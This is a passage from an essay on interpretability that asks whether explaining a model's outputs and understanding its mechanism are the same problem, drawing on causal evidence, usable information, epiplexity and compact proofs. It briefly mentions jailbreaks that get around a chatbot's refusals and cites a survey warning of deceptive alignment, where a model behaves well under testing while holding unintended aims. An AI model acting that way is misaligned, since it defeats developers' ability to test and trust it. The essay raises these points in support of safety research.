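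Linear maps avoid much of the problem, and in the largest Pythia model their accuracy followed the model's progress at the task more closely. But some networks seem to store information nonlinearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps could miss it. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they recommend deciding case by case.

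Someone who holds the one-problem view could penalise long maps, as the encoder-decoder score penalises long encoders. But a long map that makes no errors would still score best once the account had to cover enough cases, as a full copy of the network does.

An applicant and an auditor could instead agree in advance on which maps to allow. They can limit their explanations to everyday properties, because that is a choice about what they are willing to hear, but their agreement can't determine whether a network stores information linearly. If they choose the wrong kind of map, the best account allowed may still misdescribe the mechanism.

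### What each kind of evidence supports

Two papers from 2026 advise researchers on how much to conclude from such experiments. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests but sometimes fails to do so because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

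| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| **Association:** a layer's activations predict whether the chatbot will refuse. | People can read refusal off this layer. | The chatbot computes refusal in this layer. |
| **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often it refuses. | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested. | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new jailbreaks. |
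| **Counterfactual:** for one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have caused a refusal. | The change would have worked in that case. | The change would work for other prompts. |

By this standard, researchers often claim too much. A sparse autoencoder provides only associational evidence until someone intervenes on its features. Experiments that disable a circuit show what disabling it does on the prompts tested, but they don't show that it is the only circuit that could explain the behaviour.

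Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to say which hypotheses their evidence cannot separate, and which therefore form an equivalence class. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one may look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet will distinguish them. Likewise, AND, OR, "copy x₁" and "copy x₂" form an equivalence class for someone who has seen a model's outputs only for inputs whose two bits are equal. That person can say that the model returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), since all four functions do, but not that it uses x₂.

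This advice allows a limited version of the one-problem view. If people claim only what every hypothesis in the class has in common, explaining the behaviour and interpreting the mechanism can lead to the same claims. But people may learn very little about the mechanism from those claims.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to separate several conclusions that researchers tend to confuse. Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Evidence that a component affects the output does not show what the component does, and knowing the functions of several components does not show how they work together.

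The effect of disabling part of a system can be misleading about what that part does. When researchers temporarily silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing was disrupted immediately, but when they destroyed the region permanently, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its effect did not reveal the region's own function. When researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, which are components that move information between words, later components can partly compensate, so a small change in the output does not show that the disabled heads did little.

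Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. Researchers can compare several interventions to learn how components work together. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor region recovered after researchers briefly silenced it, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both halves. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

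They also advise researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis. A mechanism may be stable at one level and vary at another. For example, individual dictionary entries vary between training runs. This could explain part of the dispute about modular addition, since networks may share a general algorithm but carry it out differently.

### Inputs unlike those already explained

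Suppose every past applicant to a bank had both late payments and high debt, or neither. One model refuses people with both problems (AND), and another refuses people with either (OR). The models make the same decisions about all of these applicants, so the same account of those decisions fits both perfectly. The bank then starts lending in a new region, where someone with high debt and no late payments applies. The first model approves her and the second refuses her. An auditor who had correctly identified the rule inside each model could have predicted this before the bank received any applications from the region.

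Two mechanisms that compute the same function give the same output for every input. But people can rarely test a large model on every input, and Kästner and Crook argue that knowing how its parts work together helps people predict its behaviour on the inputs they haven't tested.

A major reason AI safety researchers study mechanisms is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that developers build increasingly powerful systems without knowing how they will act in unfamiliar situations. They say that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while having aims its developers did not intend. Such a model could behave identically to a trustworthy one in every test. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear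 whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to solve this problem.

Mechanistic explanations can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proved brittle when the prompts changed. The alignment maps that failed on new names had the same weakness. An auditor who explains a model by its internal steps therefore still has to test that explanation on inputs from outside the population she used to find it.

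Internal steps also matter when people change a model, even after they have tested every input. Zhong and colleagues' two networks gave the same answers to all 3,481 pairs of numbers. When the researchers reduced each network's representation of the numbers to its three main circles, the ordinary network still answered every pair correctly, but the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Pizza algorithm would produce this pattern, because a single circle gives almost no information about numbers on opposite sides of it.

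## Does information measure understanding?

The encoder-decoder argument measures accounts of a model in bits, so two sets of features count as equally informative whenever they carry the same number of bits about the output. But a person may find one set easier to understand than the other. For example, a letter and its encrypted copy carry the same information, but a reader without the key can understand only the letter.

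### A readable feature and a scrambled one

Mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. If a function h is reversible, then I(h(X);Y) = I(X;Y), because h(X) determines X.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have late payments and half have savings, and the two are unrelated. The bank's model refuses everyone with late payments. A plain code describes each applicant with two digits, the first for late payments and the second for savings. A scrambled code keeps the second digit but replaces the first with 1 if the two original digits differ and 0 if they match.

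| Applicant | Plain code | Scrambled code | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, no savings | 00 | 00 | approve |
| No late payments, savings | 01 | 11 | approve |
| Late payments, no savings | 10 | 10 | refuse |
| Late payments, savings | 11 | 01 | refuse |

Both codes have 1 bit of mutual information with the decision. In the plain code, a reader can tell the decision from the first digit. The scrambled code encrypts the decision with savings as the key, so each digit on its own leaves the decision at even odds, and a reader has to compare the two digits.

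The encoder-decoder score barely distinguishes the two codes. Scrambling the digits and then unscrambling them adds a few bits to the account, and those bits count only once no matter how many applicants the account covers. Even with strong encryption, an account that includes the key need not be much longer. Two accounts can therefore have nearly the same score even though an applicant could follow only one of them.

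### Every layer has all the information

Mutual information has a more basic problem inside neural networks. Some researchers had proposed that a layer's mutual information with the input falls during training, as though the network were discarding unneeded details. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that this mutual information cannot fall in many ordinary networks.

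Their argument applies to deterministic networks, which always produce the same activations for the same input. If the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, then for almost any weights, different inputs produce different activations, even if the activations differ only in the tenth decimal place. The activations therefore identify the input, so their mutual information with it equals the input's entropy, whatever the network has learned. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite.

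The reported falls came from rounding the activations into bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a unit activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 before training, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 afterwards. With bins 0.25 wide, the activations occupy four bins before training and two afterwards, so the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1, although the true figure is 2 bits both times. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimates track how tightly the activations cluster. When they shrank the bins for a network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimates rose to the 12 bits needed to tell all the inputs apart.

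Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the fall without any randomness in training, so randomness could not be its cause. In the 2019 journal version, they attributed it mainly to the shape of the units' activation function. Tanh flattens at both ends, so activations pile up there and share bins, whereas linear units have no such limits and show no fall. But they found that layers do lose information about any part of the input that is irrelevant to the task, even if their total information about the input keeps rising.

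Goldfeld and colleagues made mutual information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every unit, so that tiny differences between activations no longer identify the input. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors with no noise or small amounts of it, and about 2,200 with a large amount. In the noisy networks, mutual information sometimes fell as inputs of the same class clustered together. Guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats in measuring it would have taken four billion samples in one experiment. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

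Later work also casts doubt on estimates of mutual information in networks without noise. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls making them "problematic, if not futile", and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) says they often give a geometric picture that depends on the estimator.

These results rule out one obvious way to find features, which is to measure how much information each layer has. They do not refute the encoder-decoder argument, which compares features with the model's output, not layers with the input. Every layer of a deterministic network also determines the output, so every layer has the same mutual information with it. The last layer of a loan network might have one unit that means "refuse", while the first has little more than the raw application, and mutual information would not distinguish them.

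### Limiting what the reader can do

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace the difficulty to an assumption in Shannon's theory, which treats the reader as someone with unlimited computing power. They replace this reader with a set V of prediction rules that a particular reader can use. A rule f in V takes the evidence x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each outcome y. It can also make a prediction with no evidence, written f[∅](y). Usable information is the number of bits by which the evidence improves the reader's best predictions:

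- H_V(Y|X) = the lowest value of E[−log₂ f[x](y)] that any rule in V can reach or approach
- H_V(Y) = the same quantity when the reader has no evidence
- I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The reader must always be free to ignore the evidence, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With smaller sets, the two codes for loan applicants are no longer equivalent:

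| What the reader can do | Usable bits in the plain code | Usable bits in the scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Look at one digit | 1 | 0 |
| Add up weighted digits, as in logistic regression | 1 | 0 |
| Compare the two digits | 1 | 1 |

Processing data can never increase its mutual information with something else, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the text using the public key, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the text's topic. For a reader limited to ordinary language processing, the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates some. A neural network can do something similar when it turns pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

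Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the set of rules is not too complex, an estimate from a sample will probably be close to the true value, with an error typically inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Limiting the reader also removes an odd consequence of using mutual information to judge explanations. A deterministic model's output depends only on its input, so H(Y|X) = 0, and no explanation can add information about the decision for an ideal reader who already has the application. Yet an applicant can know everything in her file and have no idea what the model will decide.

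*Conditional probing* (2021) extends usable information to several variables, so researchers can measure what one source adds to what a reader already has. The amount an explanation E adds would be H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,E). If the applicant has the scrambled code but can look at only one digit at a time, a note about her late payments adds a full bit, even though someone who could read the whole code could compute the note from it.

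### Separating structure from noise

A million random digits contain a lot of information but almost nothing to understand. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, that excludes such randomness. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

Their definition starts from the shortest two-part description of the data X. Among all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within T steps, let P\* be the one that minimises

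|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P\*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term, the bits that remain unpredictable even with P\*.

Uniformly random digits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every digit the same probability. A repeating pattern has little of either. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random digits. If it turns 1,000 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of its output is at most 1,000 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer without time to work out the seed, the output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as truly random digits and almost no epiplexity.

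They also tested networks on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update in steps, each cell following a simple rule based on its own state and its neighbours'. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, they learned quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the measured entropy was high and the epiplexity negligible. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, which indicated much learnable structure. The programs that generate the three sets of data are about equally short, so program length alone would not have distinguished them.

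The order of the data also affects epiplexity, although Shannon's theory gives the same total information for either order. Networks predicting a chess game's final board from its moves could follow the moves one by one. Predicting the moves from the final board was harder and left more entropy, but the estimated epiplexity was also higher. The difference disappeared when the networks had little computing power.

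Epiplexity has a version for predicting one thing from another. If X is the bank's applicants and Y is the model's decisions on them, this version resembles the encoder-decoder score with a time limit. The program serves as both encoder and decoder, its length is the epiplexity, and the time-bounded entropy is what it fails to predict. The best account of the same decisions might change with more computing time, which would make an explanation depend on the computing budget as well as the population.

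Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much they learn. The quick method adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss. If the loss is 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits over four steps, the estimate is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. A more rigorous method measures how many bits it takes to train a student network from a teacher, and typically takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimates are usually several times larger, but the two correlate well, so the quick method is better for ranking datasets than for giving exact bit counts.

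Epiplexity has a weakness as a measure of human understanding because the program that holds the structure is, in practice, a trained network, and a person may not understand that network any better than the one she wanted to explain. The time limit also does little to make the program readable, since a computer can unscramble the two-digit code almost instantly and can decrypt a text quickly if the program contains the key. Finzi and colleagues allow for limits on memory or on the kind of model instead of time, but they are interested in choosing training data and do not propose a limit that matches a human reader.

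### Choosing a human reader

Suppose the applicant and the auditor agree on a single reader, and let V contain the predictions that this reader can make. The encoder-decoder argument then works as before, with usable information in place of mutual information. Among accounts of equal length, the features most useful to this reader also give them the most accurate explanation. A reader who can look at only one digit needs late payments to be a separate feature, while one who can compare digits could use either code.

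This keeps the encryption example from refuting the equivalence, but it also changes the claim. The one-problem view was meant to define features relative to data, and it now defines them relative to data and a reader. Neither the model nor the data determines who the reader is. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability also depends on a particular user.

Someone has to decide whom an explanation is for before anyone can count its bits, so the reader's needs take priority over the measurement. A supporter of the distinct-goals view could say that this concedes the main point. However, it does not show that explaining and interpreting are different tasks once the reader is chosen. The encoder-decoder argument already required agreement on which encoders and decoders to accept, and usable information makes part of that agreement explicit.

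The agreement is hard to write down in practice. A researcher can define the set of all weighted sums, but nobody can list the predictions that a loan applicant could make after reading a page of text. If the set is too broad, the reader does the model's computation, much as unrestricted alignment maps can perform the computation that researchers attribute to a network.

People also learn, so a reader's set of rules can grow. In *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that researchers should treat interpretability as communication between a model and the person interpreting it. In this view, a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated, but mechanistic research has concentrated on faithfulness. Ayonrinde proposes using a model's representations to teach people new concepts,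 through "pre-explanation learning" and "mechanistic Socratic explanation".

The scrambled code shows why teaching matters. A reader who looks at one digit gets no information from it, but the same reader gets a full bit per applicant after learning to compare the digits. This improvement is entirely in the reader, since the code and the model have not changed. If the lesson takes 50 bits to state, the reader gains that much information after 50 applicants.

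Ayonrinde's definition of interpretability as "the process of explaining neural networks in a human-understandable way" comes close to the one-problem view. But the emphasis on teaching is a reason to treat applicants and auditors differently. An auditor may spend months learning what a network's unfamiliar features mean, but an applicant who wants to know about one refusal is unlikely to, so the best account for her has to use concepts she already has.

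### Testing readers on their predictions

Researchers can test what a human reader can do, even though nobody can write it down. They can give people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and compare those predictions with ones made without the explanation. The improvement, measured in bits, estimates how much information those people can use from the explanation.

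Suppose people without an explanation assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible loan decisions, so their log loss is 1 bit per decision. With an explanation, they assign a probability of 0.9 to the actual decision in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.1 in the tenth. Their average log loss falls to about 0.47 bits, so the explanation provides about 0.53 bits of information per decision.

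That average doesn't show that the explanation misleads one applicant. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that applies to individual cases and can be negative. In the tenth case, the log loss rises from 1 bit to about 3.3 bits, so the explanation provides about −2.3 bits of usable information to someone predicting that decision. The tenth applicant has reason to object to this, even though an auditor who cares about average accuracy may accept it.

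Asking people whether an explanation seems good is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues review 362 publications and sort their automatic measures of explanation quality into 41 groups. They still regard tests with people as the gold standard for judging whether explanations help people. But they warn that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful, and that when an explanation looks strange, people cannot confidently tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, which they often don't examine.

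Some researchers have already tested predictions directly. Andrew Bell's team used people as the readers, and Heap and colleagues used a language model.

Using a language model as the reader costs less than using a person, but the model may be able to use different information. If it could compare the digits of the scrambled code and an applicant could not, its score would overstate how much the code helps her. The score also depends on what the reader is asked. Heap and colleagues' test had questions only about when a dictionary entry was active, so random networks often scored about as well as trained ones.

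Testers also need to keep the answer out of the explanation, since an explanation that only reveals the output would score perfectly. It helps to ask about inputs the explanation was not written for. To score an explanation of a mechanism, testers would also have to ask what happens after someone changes the model's internal states.

### How short an accurate explanation can be

Human limits matter more if accurate explanations have to be long. Rao derives several bounds on their length using the Kolmogorov complexity K(g), which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function g.

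If the shortest program for an explanation g is shorter than the shortest program for the model f by more than a small constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would not need a longer one. The proof does not establish how many inputs they differ on, or whether any of those inputs will ever occur.

Rao uses this result to argue that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error. But the proof measures worst-case error, so for a model that outputs yes or no, an explanation that is wrong about one combination of inputs has the same error as one that is wrong about all of them. If the model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally common, an explanation that is wrong about one combination fails less than once in a million decisions,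 which a regulator might well consider negligible.

Rao also claims that an explanation with no average error must be as long as the model. This is true if every input can occur, but the proof fails when the population leaves some inputs out. Suppose a loan model with 20 yes-or-no inputs refuses people with late payments whenever the last input is 0, and follows an arbitrary table of decisions whenever it is 1. The table takes 524,288 bits to write down. If the last input is 0 for every real applicant, the short rule about late payments predicts every decision without error. Rao's proof assumes that the short rule plus the missing decisions would still be shorter than the model's shortest description, but the missing decisions can take up all the bits that the rule saved.

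Accounts stated relative to data can therefore be much shorter than the model, which favors the one-problem view. Another of Rao's theorems supports the same conclusion for models whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. One can roughly explain such a model by dividing the input space into small boxes and giving one output for each. If each side of a box covers a tenth of an input's range, one input needs 10 boxes, two need 100 and ten need 10 billion.

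Rao shows that only the boxes containing data matter. If data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with the tenth power of the required precision rather than the thousandth power. Ten billion boxes would still be far too many to read, but that number is an upper bound. A model that follows a simple rule could have a much shorter explanation.

One theorem links program length directly to mutual information. If a model's output carries h bits about its input, and an explanation's length is less than h by more than some constant, Rao claims that the explanation must have some average error. The proof relies on the inequality

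H(g(X)) ≤ K(g) + a constant,

which implies that a program's output cannot have much more entropy than the program has bits.

The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. One short program computes it for inputs of any length, so K(g) stays the same as the inputs grow. Let the identity map be both the model and the explanation, and let the input be a million random bits. The output then has a million bits of entropy, so h is a million bits, while the explanation is far shorter and has zero error. Rao's definitions allow this case because any function can be a model and any sufficiently short function can be an explanation.

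The inequality would hold for a message, since a 50-bit message can carry at most 50 bits of information. It can fail for a rule, because most of the information in the rule's output can come from its input, which the reader also has. Requiring g to have at most 2^K(g) different outputs would repair the inequality, and models with yes-or-no outputs easily meet this requirement. But such a model's output carries at most 1 bit about its input, so the theorem would apply only to explanations shorter than one bit.

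The AND model is a counterexample to another step in the same proof, the assumption that an explanation's output carries no more information about the input than the model's output does. When the two inputs are independent, the model's output carries 0.811 bits about them, while the output of the simpler explanation "the output equals x₁" carries 1 bit.

Rao is right that a model with no pattern has no short, accurate explanation, but overstates how long the explanation must be. For a random yes-or-no function of 20 inputs, the theorem implies that almost any explanation shorter than the full table of 1,048,576 bits will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. But a program could store three quarters of the table, which takes 786,432 bits, and answer "no" everywhere else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining quarter, or 12.5% of the full table. Rao's counting argument works for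 explanations of up to about 189,000 bits, or 18% of the table.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Proofs can also measure how much shorter an account of a model's behaviour becomes when we understand its mechanism. Suppose a loan model has ten yes-or-no inputs. It adds 10 points for late payments, adds or subtracts 0.7 points for each of the other nine inputs that is "yes", and refuses anyone with more than 5 points. An auditor who wants to prove that it refuses exactly the people with late payments could run all 1,024 combinations of inputs. If she knows how the model works, she can use the weights instead.

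Suppose five of the small weights are positive and add at most 3.5 points in total, while the other four are negative and subtract at most 2.8. Applicants with late payments then always have at least 7.2 points, and the others never have more than 3.5. The ten weights are therefore enough to prove the claim for all 1,024 combinations.

An even shorter proof might use only the size of the small weights, not their signs. It would then have to allow for all nine pushing in the same direction, for a total of 6.3 points. That is enough to reverse any decision, so this proof cannot establish the claim, even though the claim is true.

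Gross and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

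Shortening a proof also tended to loosen its bound. The networks contained many small deviations from the mechanism the researchers had identified, with no pattern a short proof could use. The proofs had to allow for the worst case, as in the loan example, and the resulting errors accumulated from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to using the method more widely.

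In some experiments, knowing a network's mechanism made it possible to prove facts about its outputs with less computation, which supports a connection between explaining behaviour and understanding mechanisms. But someone can also prove such facts without understanding anything about how the network works, for example by running a small network on every possible input to find its exact accuracy.
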